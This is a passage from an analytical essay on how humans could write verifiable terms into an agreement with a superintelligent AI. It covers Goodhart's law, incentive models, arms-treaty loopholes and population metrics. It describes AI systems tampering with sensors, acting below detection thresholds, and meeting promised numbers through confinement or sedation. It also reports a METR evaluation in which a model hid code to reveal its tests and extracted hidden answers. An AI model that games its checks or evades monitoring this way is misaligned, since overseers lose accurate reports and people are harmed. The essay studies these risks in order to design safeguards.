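An AI that knew an instrument's detection threshold could act below it undetected. In the Australian example, if the AI occupied only 0.01% of the territory, or about 770 square kilometres (roughly the land area of New York City), 300 random visits would have about a 3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 visits.

Writing the threshold into the agreement would make the clause checkable, but it would also permit everything below the threshold. A ban with no threshold sets a clearer standard but allows accusations that nobody can settle, like the one about Lop Nur. It is better to choose quantities for which any breach small enough to hide is also small enough to tolerate. A hidden warehouse in a territory might be tolerable, but a hidden weapons factory wouldn't be, even if both covered the same area.

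### Tampered instruments

An instrument's reading is evidence of an outcome only if the instrument is reliable. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs the security system for a vault that holds a diamond, while humans watch through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions and picks the series whose footage looks best to humans. It might stop the thieves, but it might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage could look equally good in every case. Christiano and his coauthors think adding independent sensors is wise, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated AI might defeat them all. They would prefer to train the AI to report what it knows, including whether the camera still shows the real room. However, humans can only mark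 its answers in cases they understand, and in those cases an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what humans would believe.

Researchers have made only partial progress since then. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a possibility, which it doesn't claim is likely, that tiny machines could replace the objects in a room and reproduce the result of almost any experiment. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, recreated the vault as short computer programs that sometimes removed the diamond and faked the measurements, and built three other tests with the same structure. Their detectors beat simple methods on most of the tests but fell short of the best possible performance. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*,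 got models to reveal facts the researchers had trained them to deny knowing. Success was easier to judge than it would be with a real secret, because the researchers already knew the answer. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director writes that when a model fails, nobody can yet tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. He gives the centre's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. So for now, humans couldn't count on the AI to tell them it had tampered with an instrument, and would need quantities for which tampering is hard or would take a lot of resources.

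### How the four families compare

The ratings in the table are rough judgements that assume the AI hasn't already corrupted the instruments. They depend heavily on the wording of the term. A promise about air or temperature rates well on most properties, but a promise not to alter human bodies rates badly because a change could be subtle and people might not know what to look for.

Promises of resources also differ in how easily humans can check them. Humans can measure a fixed amount of sunlight with simple instruments. To check a promise of 1% of all the energy in use, they would also have to measure all the energy the AI uses, perhaps across the solar system. They could look for waste heat, but the AI would have a reason to understate its total.

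| Property | Population and health | Territory | Physical non-interference | Resource shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments humans can repair | Good: people can count people | Good on land, poor in deep sea and space | Good for air and temperature, poor for changes to bodies | Good for sunlight, poor for the AI's total use |
| Many independent measurers | Good | Good on land, poor in deep sea and space | Good for air and temperature, fair for bodies | Good for sunlight, poor for the AI's total use |
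| Small sample is enough | Good | Fair: small intrusions escape | Good for gases that mix through the air, poor for local changes | Good for sunlight, poor for the AI's total use |
| Record older than the agreement | Good in most countries | Good: maps and satellite images | Good for air and temperature, fair for bodies | Good for sunlight, none for the AI's total use |
| Soon enough to matter | Good for mass deaths, poor for falling births | Good for open occupation, poor for hidden | Fair: natural variation can mask slow change | Good for sunlight, poor for the AI's total use |
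| Faking costs more than complying | Good if counters meet people, poor if they rely on registers | Fair: hiding underground may be cheap | Good for air and temperature, poor for bodies | Good for sunlight, poor for the AI's total use |

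## Why do measured terms come apart from what they stand for?

Good instruments could confirm that eight billion people are alive, or that farms get as much sunlight as before. Neither reading would show whether people still had the lives they chose those measures to protect.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Officials had noticed steady statistical relationships, such as the one between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and tried to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart concluded that such a pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's account of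 audits in British universities. She observed that the auditors looked less at the education of students than at what the universities provided for it.

### Four ways a measure can fail

A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who can't play (an example from *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Height is only loosely related to ability, so the tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart. In its simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error. If the goal and the error vary equally, someone who scores 4 points above average on the measure will typically be only 2 points above average on the goal.

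The loss here is modest, because a higher score still means a better player on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, then among the highest scorers a higher score goes with a worse result.

A measure can also track the goal in every situation anyone has observed but stop tracking it in more extreme ones. This is called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Similarly, people in countries that use more electricity per head tend to be better off, but an AI that had promised humans a large supply could send it all to heaters in an empty desert, a situation no past data covers. *Embedded Agency* rates this failure as harder to anticipate than the coach's, because the change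 is sharp and happens only once someone optimizes hard for the measure.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A planner who puts windmills wherever the wind is strong may build so many that they slow the wind. A teacher who alters the marks raises the scores without teaching the pupils anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose aims differ from those of the people who chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such a party can deliberately cause any of the other kinds of Goodhart failure. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. A superintelligence that wanted resources for itself would be in the same position as the cobra breeders, but with far more ways to earn the reward.

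### How much a partial measure captures

Economists have worked out how much a buyer loses by paying for only part of what they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so as to drill the skills on the test. (In 1989 one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test.)

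Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) sets out a simple version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, $a = (a_1, a_2)$. The employer values the result at $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$ but can measure only $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. Effort costs the worker $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, and the worker earns a salary plus a bonus of $b$ per unit of the measure.

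The worker does best by choosing $a = bg$, so all the effort follows the measure. The total gain to both sides, leaving out random noise, is then

$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\,(g \cdot g)$$

which is largest when $b = (f \cdot g)/(g \cdot g)$. At that bonus the gain is $(f \cdot g)^2 / 2(g \cdot g)$. If the employer could pay for value directly, the worker would choose $a = f$ and the gain would be $(f \cdot f)/2$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible gain that the best contract captures:

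$$\frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{(f \cdot f)(g \cdot g)} = \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this share and credits the use of the cosine to the economist George Baker.

Suppose the two tasks matter equally but the measure registers only the first, so $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,0)$. The best bonus is 1. The worker puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, which creates a value of 1 at a cost of ½. With full measurement, the worker would put one unit into each task and create a value of 2 at a cost of 1. The contract therefore achieves a net gain of ½, half of what was possible. The angle between $f$ and $g$ is 45°, and $\cos^2 45°$ is ½. A more sensitive version of the same measure wouldn't help, because the employer would pay a smaller bonus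 per unit.

A measure can track value closely for many years and still be a bad outcome term. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price, which rise and fall together because booms and recessions affect both. If the firm pays managers for earnings, they will neglect the long-term work that also affects the share price. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore judges a measure by how much it distorts effort, as well as by how much luck affects it. When humans choose outcome terms, the fact that a statistic has moved with human welfare for a century is weak evidence that a superintelligence working to improve the statistic would improve anyone's welfare.

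The share equals the squared cosine only if the tasks are independent and equally hard for the worker. If work on one task makes the other easier, an incomplete measure does better, and in Budde's example the share rises from a half to three-quarters. If the tasks instead interfere with each other to the same degree, and the worker can gain on the measured task by damaging the other, his formula gives a share of only a quarter in the case above.

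Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude from their model that if an unmeasurable task is essential, as care and attention to detail are in home repairs, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. They assume that people will do some work without extra reward and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers. An AI that keeps its word and cares about nothing else lacks this willingness, so humans couldn't rely on it to do the tasks they left unmeasured.

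### What a floor leaves standing

If the employer dropped the bonus and required a measured output of at least 1, the worker in this model would still put one unit into the first task and nothing into the second. But unlike the worker, who starts with nothing done, a superintelligence would start in a world full of things people already have, and it could remove the ones the agreement doesn't list as well as neglect them.

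Least-cost compliance amounts to a minimisation problem. Write $x$ for the state of the world, as a list of the amount of each good in it, and $C(x)$ for the resources the AI gives up by bringing about or keeping that state. Its problem is

$$\min_x\ C(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \ge m_i \ \text{ for every listed good } i$$

where $m_i$ is the promised minimum. A listed good will tend to end up exactly at its minimum. If the agreement promises everyone 2,100 kilocalories a day, people will get 2,100 kilocalories, in whatever form takes the least land and energy.

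Unlisted goods appear nowhere in the constraint. Take one unit of such a good, say a hectare of forest, and compare three yearly amounts of resources:

- $u$ is what the AI could gain by putting the hectare to its own use.
- $r$ is what it would spend on removing the forest, spread over the years of the agreement.
- $h$ is what the forest saves the AI in meeting its listed promises, for example by keeping a river clean that people drink from.

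The AI leaves the forest alone only if

$$h + r > u$$

So an unlisted good survives if the AI needs it for a listed one, if removing it takes more than leaving it, or if the two reasons together are strong enough. With invented numbers, and a promise to keep eight billion people alive:

| Unlisted good | Saves ($h$) | Removal ($r$) | Other use ($u$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects that pollinate crops | 4 | 1 | 3 | They stay |
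| The same insects, once a machine can pollinate for 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | They go |
| A forest on good land | 1 | 2 | 6 | It goes |
| A ruined castle on a bare rock | 0 | 2 | 1 | It stays |

The insects lose their protection even though they pollinate as well as they ever did. The AI will never value them at more than the cheapest substitute would take, so every substitute it invents lowers $h$. Its growing abilities would probably lower $r$ and raise $u$ as well. In a permanent agreement $r$ counts for very little, since a single expense spread over thousands of years is close to zero. (An AI that cared much more about the near future would give it more weight.)

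The same inequality gives some reasons for hope. If the AI had little use for extra resources, or could get them more easily elsewhere, $u$ would be small and most things would survive by default. An AI that was unsure what keeps people alive might also preserve much of the natural world as a precaution against breaking its promise, though it would have less reason to do so as it learned more.

Floors remove some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law, because the AI has no reason to push the measure to extreme values. But many possible worlds would meet a floor of eight billion living people, and the AI would look for the one that takes the fewest resources. Most of what people value takes land, energy or attention to keep, so the AI would tend to favour worlds without those things. The population could stay in its normal range while the rest of the world became very strange.

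### When the AI maximises instead

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known theorem on incomplete instructions, which concerns an AI that maximises the goal it is given. A person cares about several features of the world but gives the AI a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but all the features draw on shared resources.

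One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the AI to maximise revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. If the AI continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is about 14, lower than at the start. The designers would have seen their metrics, revenue and engagement, improve throughout.

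Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's changes to the world settle down, every feature left out of the goal ends at its lowest possible level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little more to increase a feature that the goal includes.

They also prove that, however the AI pursues its goal, the person's welfare will eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or bad for the person. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states at least as good as any given level must be compact.) This holds, for example, if each feature brings diminishing benefit for the resources it uses, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall far enough to do that much harm. If every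 unmentioned feature has a tolerable natural minimum, the damage is limited.

The proof about unmentioned features doesn't use the person's preferences, so its result also applies to an AI that meets the floors and wants everything else for itself. The AI's own use of resources takes the place of the mentioned feature, and each floor becomes the lowest level that a listed feature can reach. Everything then falls to its floor, or to its natural minimum if it has none. On the website, floors of 5 for revenue and engagement would leave the designers with only those two, a total of 10. That is worse than the 14 they get from the maximiser, because the maximiser puts the resources it takes from diversity and well-being into other things they want, while the AI with the floors keeps those resources for itself.

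The theorem reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than the inequality above because it makes two further assumptions. It assumes that every feature competes for resources, which excludes cases where one good supports another, and that the AI can reduce a feature without effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be avoided if the AI leaves unmentioned features as they are, or if humans can keep revising its goal faster than it changes the world. Either condition would be hard to secure in an agreement with a superintelligence.

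### Cruisers and warheads

Treaties between rival states test the theory with real parties, though their terms were mostly limits on weapons. A state that wants power and has agreed to limit one weapon can spend the money it saves on another that the treaty doesn't cover.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Apart from aircraft carriers, a warship counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships a navy could have.

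The 1922 limits on capital ships largely stopped battleship building until the 1930s. Meanwhile the navies designed cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest size and guns a ship could have without counting as a capital ship. By 1930 they needed another treaty, signed in London, which limited cruisers with the larger guns to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Those 45 ships were allowed about 435,000 tons in total, well above Japan's entire 1922 allowance for capital ships.

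The American delegation had proposed limits on the smaller ships in Washington, but France refused to limit submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the vessels it would need to hunt them. The navies would have built some large cruisers without any treaty, so not all 45 ships can be attributed to it. How closely the ships matched the 10,000-ton limit is better evidence of the treaty's effect, since that is hard to explain without it.

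The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and roughly 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and also limited launchers on submarines. Each side could count the other's launchers without its cooperation by photographing silos and shipyards from satellites, but the photographs didn't show how many warheads each missile carried.

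The United States began deploying Minuteman III missiles in 1970, each with three warheads that could strike separate targets. By 1975 they filled 550 of its 1,054 silos. The other missiles carried one warhead each, so the same silos now held 2,154 warheads. The navy put Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, on 31 submarines. Each submarine had 16 launch tubes, so 496 tubes held nearly 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union began testing its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and eventually had 308 very large ones that could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all.

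The American programme was already running when the two sides signed, so SALT I failed to stop the growth in warheads rather than causing it. They had discussed a ban on multiple warheads and couldn't agree on one, partly because the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground to check it. For outcome terms this is the more troubling lesson. The negotiators knew that warheads mattered more than silos, and they limited what a satellite could count. (Later treaties introduced rules for counting warheads as well.)

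Britain could respond to a Japanese cruiser with one of its own, but humans without leverage over a superintelligent AI could not respond in kind. For them, a gap between a measured term and what it stands for could probably matter more than it did under the treaties.

### AI systems that game their tests

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem to the problem of specifying a reward for an AI. In both cases, the agent may pursue what someone measures at the expense of what that person wants. Until recently, the examples from AI were mostly accidents. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a scoring program that might have learned to favour long answers because good answers tend to be long. A model trained to score well would then write longer answers that were no better. The 2022 paper leaves out deliberate manipulation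 of the scorer because the models of the time weren't capable enough, but it warns that later ones might be.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

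The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the longest figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 11,400 hours.

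GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules of its tests in order to pass them, so it is a poor guide to how an AI that keeps its word would behave. Such an AI would obey a written rule against reading the hidden tests, but it would have no reason to obey a rule that everyone had in mind and nobody had written down. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Its testers could inspect the model's written reasoning and decide afterwards what to count. The parties to an agreement would need to decide this before they signed, because a superintelligence could argue for the reading that suited it.

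One limit of METR's report is that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since that suggested OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer signs of cheating, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

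## What would a guarantee of human numbers and health secure?

Negotiators who wanted to protect human life would probably start by asking how many people are alive, how many die and at what age. They could ask for at least five kinds of guarantee:

- A headcount is the number of people alive. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute based on United Nations projections, puts it at 8.30 billion for 2026.
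- Excess deaths are the deaths in a period beyond the number that earlier years would lead people to expect. At the projected rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people, about 64 million people will die in 2026.
- Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if this year's death rates at each age never changed. It is 73.8 years.
- Infant mortality is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 born alive, currently 25.9.
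- Healthy life expectancy counts a year of poor health as only part of a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) put it at 61.9 years in 2021, when full life expectancy was 71.4.

Excess deaths are a useful measure because nobody has to agree on what killed people. Governments reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, but the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for the same period.

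Life expectancy takes more calculation. Write $\ell(a)$ for the share of newborns who would still be alive at age $a$ under this year's death rates. Adding up those shares over all ages gives

$$e_0=\int_0^\infty \ell(a)\,da$$

For healthy life expectancy, statisticians multiply $\ell(a)$ by $1-d(a)$, where $d(a)$ is the average burden of illness at that age, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The burdens come largely from surveys in which people compare imaginary illnesses. The economist Sudhir Anand has criticised a related measure of disease for underestimating the health problems of women and children, according to LSE's notice for his lecture *Global Health and Inequality* (2019). A superintelligence could dispute these burden estimates indefinitely, whereas deaths are much harder to dispute.

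A limit on deaths per 1,000 people would become harder to meet as the population ages. Today's rate is low because the world's population is young. In a population whose size and age mix stay constant, the annual death rate is 1 divided by life expectancy, so a life expectancy of 73.8 years gives 13.6 deaths per 1,000 people. An AI that had promised to keep the rate below 8.4 forever would eventually have to raise life expectancy to about 120 or keep the population young by adding more and more children. A long agreement should therefore limit the death rate at each age.

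The existing data are good in rich countries and patchy elsewhere. The UN's estimates cover 237 countries and areas and use 1,910 censuses, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The WHO estimated in 2021 that about four in ten of the world's deaths go unregistered. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the Dominican Republic* reports that infant deaths in that country were under-reported by an estimated 43.8% in 2010. Demographers fill such gaps with surveys and models. The resulting estimates are good enough for planning schools, but a superintelligence could dispute any figure it didn't like.

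### Following 83,000 people

Humans don't need complete registers to notice that more people are dying. They can follow a random sample. Suppose the normal death rate is 7.6 per 1,000 a year, close to today's, and inspectors want to detect a rise of 10%, to 8.36. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of people they need:

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\,s_0 + 0.842\,s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

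Here $p_0$ is the normal rate, 0.0076, and $p_1$ is the raised rate, 0.00836. For each rate $p$, $s$ is the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which measures how much chance affects the count of deaths. The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The numerator is about 0.2195 and the denominator is 0.00076, so squaring the quotient gives about 83,400 people, each followed for one year. About 634 of them would die in a normal year, and about 697 after a 10% rise. The inspectors would raise the alarm above 675 deaths.

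As with random visits to a territory, the size of the whole makes no difference, but the size of the rise matters a great deal:

| Rise in the death rate | Extra deaths worldwide each year | People to follow for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63 million | About 1,050 |
| 10% | 6.3 million | About 83,400 |
| 1% | 630,000 | About 8.1 million |

A single government could survey even the number of people in the last row. India's Sample Registration System follows roughly eight million people. A local recorder notes births and deaths as they happen, a supervisor surveys the same households every six months, and officials compare the two lists. Neighbours share water, food and epidemics, so their deaths aren't independent, and a real survey would therefore need more people than the table gives.

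The sample must be random, and humans must draw it. A sample of 83,400 is about one person in every 100,000. If the AI chose those people, or could work out who they were, it could give them excellent care, neglect everybody else and pass the test. Drawing the names at the end of the year would help, because by then it would be too late for the AI to give those people special care. But inspectors couldn't count the deaths by knocking on doors, because if everyone in a household had died, nobody would answer. They would need a list of residents made at the start of the year, preferably on paper, and dice to pick names from it at the end.

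### Decree 770

In 1966 Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, tried to raise the number of births through Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women and made modern contraceptives almost impossible to get. Until then, abortion had been Romanians' main form of birth control. Live births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, according to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, which attributes part of the increase to police officers stationed in hospitals. Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026) notes that working women had to attend a monthly gynaecological examination or lose their medical care and pensions, and that couples who stayed childless for two years without a medical reason paid extra tax.

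Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, give the figures before and after:

| | Before the ban | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per woman | 1.9 | 3.6 (1967–68), 2.9 (1970), about 2.3 (1985–89) | 1.8 (1990) |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 85 (1965) | 169 (1989) | 84 (within a year) |

Unsafe abortion caused 147 of the 169 deaths in 1989. Deaths from other complications of pregnancy had continued to fall. The usual estimate is that unsafe abortions killed about 10,000 women in total. Our World in Data found no solid original source for that figure, but its own calculation gave about 9,500. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites unofficial estimates that parents abandoned 150,000 to 200,000 children or left them in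 institutions.

About 400 deaths a year in a country of some 20 million would have raised the general death rate by only 0.02 per 1,000, far too little to show up in a sample built to detect a 10% rise. Under a term that measured only headcount, the decree would have counted as compliance.

Researchers disagree about how much the decree raised the population in the long run. Geruso and Spears (2026) argue in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that policies of this kind can change yearly births a lot with little effect on how many children women have over their lives. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they explain that a woman with an unplanned baby in 1968 could avoid a later pregnancy and end up with the same number of children. The demographer Lyman Stone replies that the decree did raise fertility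 persistently, partly because the government also raised its payments to parents. *Does Abortion Liberalisation Accelerate Fertility Decline?* cites an earlier finding by Pop-Eleches that women who spent most of their fertile years under the ban had about half a child more.

Guaranteeing any fixed headcount could give an AI the motive Ceaușescu had for forcing people to have children. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and Geruso and Spears think low fertility is likely to persist. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be almost 30% smaller than the one before. Once the age mix had settled, a population of ten billion would fall to about seven billion in roughly a generation, even if nobody had harmed anyone. An AI that had guaranteed eight billion would then have to produce another billion people, and the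 clause wouldn't forbid it from using coercion.

### Cuba's missing infant deaths

Cuba has long reported very low infant mortality for a poor country. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* gives a rate of 4.0 per 1,000, the lowest in Latin America. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, argue that the figures overstate what the health system achieved. Their article, excerpted in Free Market Alternative's *Cuban infant mortality and longevity* (2026), describes doctors who face penalties if they miss health targets. These doctors can improve the figures by recording a baby who died soon after birth as a late fetal death (a death in the last months of pregnancy). Infant mortality includes only babies born alive, so the death is not counted.

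The evidence is the ratio of late fetal deaths to deaths in the first week of life, which tends to be stable because the two have many of the same causes. Gonzalez (2015) found a ratio of between 1.04 and 3.03 in the other countries he examined, and about 6 in Cuba. In an invented case with 12 reported late fetal deaths and 2 reported first-week deaths per 1,000 births, a true ratio of 3 would divide the same 14 deaths into 10.5 and 3.5, so doctors would have moved 1.5 deaths out of the infant figures. Gonzalez's correction raised Cuba's reported infant mortality rate of 5.79 to between 7.45 and 11.16.

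Nobody needed to falsify the total number of deaths. Abortions can also lower the infant mortality rate without anyone reclassifying deaths. Over 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the baby's heart, and many end the pregnancy if the scan shows a serious defect. Many women would choose that freely, but Berdine and colleagues allege that doctors press women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. A pregnancy that ends in abortion can't add an infant death, so the published rate is the same whether the woman chose the abortion or a doctor pressured her.

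*The virtues of repression*, a 2018 reply, points out that Cuba's indicators are excellent by world standards even with the proposed corrections. Geloso, Berdine and Powell (2020), in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, accept this and focus on how an authoritarian state achieves such results. Cuba's case shows that people under pressure to meet a target can shift a rate by a third or more through how they classify cases, even when the numbers aren't hiding a health disaster.

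The obvious fix is to count late fetal and infant deaths together, but the parties would first have to agree on what a late fetal death is. Countries define it differently and use different denominators to calculate its rate, and Mexico's official indicators include fetal deaths at every stage of pregnancy (Lara Lona, Buekens and colleagues, 2026, *Recalculation of the late fetal death rate in Mexico, 2013–2023*).

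### Eight billion people, life expectancy 73

Farmers keep more than 25 billion chickens, roughly three for every human, making the chicken the most numerous bird on Earth. Most of those raised for meat die at about six weeks, though a chicken can live for years. A life expectancy term would rule out such early deaths, but it would still allow farmers to keep laying hens in cages, where hens can live a fairly long time.

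Suppose the AI has promised to maintain a population of eight billion humans with a life expectancy of 73, and keeps that promise using as few resources as possible. If it gave each person ten square metres of floor, they would need 80,000 square kilometres of land, slightly less than the area of Austria. Ten-storey buildings would reduce this to 8,000. By comparison, farming alone now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land.

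Confinement would probably improve the mortality figures, since it would remove car crashes, most violence and most drinking. Patterson (2010), in *Incarcerating Death*, found that Black men in US state prisons had lower death rates than Black men outside. The difference mostly reflects how dangerous life outside was for them, but an AI could lower death rates the same way.

Sedating people would probably take even fewer resources. A person lying down all day burns perhaps 1,500 kilocalories, against the 2,100 in a typical ration. But heavy sedation causes infections, blood clots and muscle wasting, so it could push life expectancy below 73. An AI bound by both numbers might do better with a mild drug that kept people calm and able to walk around. Of the five measures, healthy life expectancy protects best against this, because illness lowers it even if nobody dies. But researchers drew up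 its lists of conditions to cover diseases and injuries, so somebody would have to decide how much of a healthy year to count for each year a calm, drugged, physically fit person lives.

The AI could meet both numbers while giving everyone the same diet, language and daily routine, which would take less effort than supplying thousands of each. Because a life expectancy of 73 is an average, the AI could also meet it by letting half of humanity die at 46 and keeping the other half alive to 100.

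A fixed floor also goes out of date. World life expectancy was 46.4 years in 1950, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). A permanent agreement made that year to guarantee this figure would now permit an AI to shorten the average life by 27 years.

### Who counts as human?

A headcount requires a rule about whom to count, and an AI that wanted to save resources would look for the least resource-intensive way to satisfy that rule. If frozen embryos counted, eight billion of them could be packed into a bathtub, since an embryo a few days old is at most about a fifth of a millimetre across. If people in frozen suspension counted as alive, the AI could freeze everybody and report a death rate of zero. It might also alter people so heavily, making them smaller or incapable of boredom, that they needed few resources and were only arguably human.

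Emulated minds raise the same question. An emulation would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, though nobody has built one. If emulations counted, the AI could meet the guarantee by running eight billion copies of one contented person.

The agreement should probably use two definitions of a human. A single narrow one, such as "a born, awake, biologically unmodified member of *Homo sapiens*", might leave people with gene therapy or brain implants unprotected, along with anyone in a coma. For meeting the promised number, the agreement should count only people whose humanity nobody could reasonably dispute. The promise not to kill should also cover every doubtful case. A frozen person would then not count toward the promised eight billion, but the AI would still be forbidden to destroy them.

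A headcount also doesn't specify which people. The world adds about 69 million people a year, so everyone in Italy could vanish and the total would still be higher at year's end. A term on deaths would catch this, since the year's deaths would nearly double, but it would not catch slow replacement. In a stable population of eight billion with a life expectancy of 73, about 110 million people die and 110 million are born every year, and within little more than a century everyone alive at the signing would have died of ordinary causes. If the AI had influenced which couples had children and how those children grew up, it could have replaced humanity with people who suited it while meeting every target.

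### Every number takes a side

How many people should there be? Philosophers have found no good general answer, and a population term has to assume one. The standard treatment is Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which considers two simple rules. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. On the average view, it is the one with the highest welfare per person. The two disagree in this invented example, where any life above 0 is worth living:

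| People | Welfare each | Total welfare (billions) | Meets a floor of eight billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 80 | 400 | No |
| 8 billion | 60 | 480 | Yes |
| 100 billion | 6 | 600 | Yes |

On the total view, the last row is best. This view implies that for any large and very happy population, some much larger one would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, the first row is best, but this view also has ugly results. If everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement on this view, because it would raise the average. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all such results and said he hadn't found one.

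A floor of eight billion people would rule out a small, happy population even if people freely chose it. A life expectancy term is an average, so humanity could shrink to a single village and still satisfy it if the villagers lived to 73. The term would also reward the AI for preventing the birth of anyone likely to die young. If a tenth of newborns would live to 50 and the rest to 76, life expectancy is 73.4. Preventing the births of the first group would raise it to 76 without extending anyone's life.

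A population floor is a minimum, not a theory of what is best. This suggests it would be better to combine a low floor, perhaps one billion people, with limits on the death rate at each age. The agreement would then let the population shrink if people wanted fewer children, but would not let the AI shrink it by killing them. A count of births could not show whether people were having fewer children by choice or because a very persuasive AI had talked them out of it, so somebody would still have to find that out.

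### What the numbers would stop

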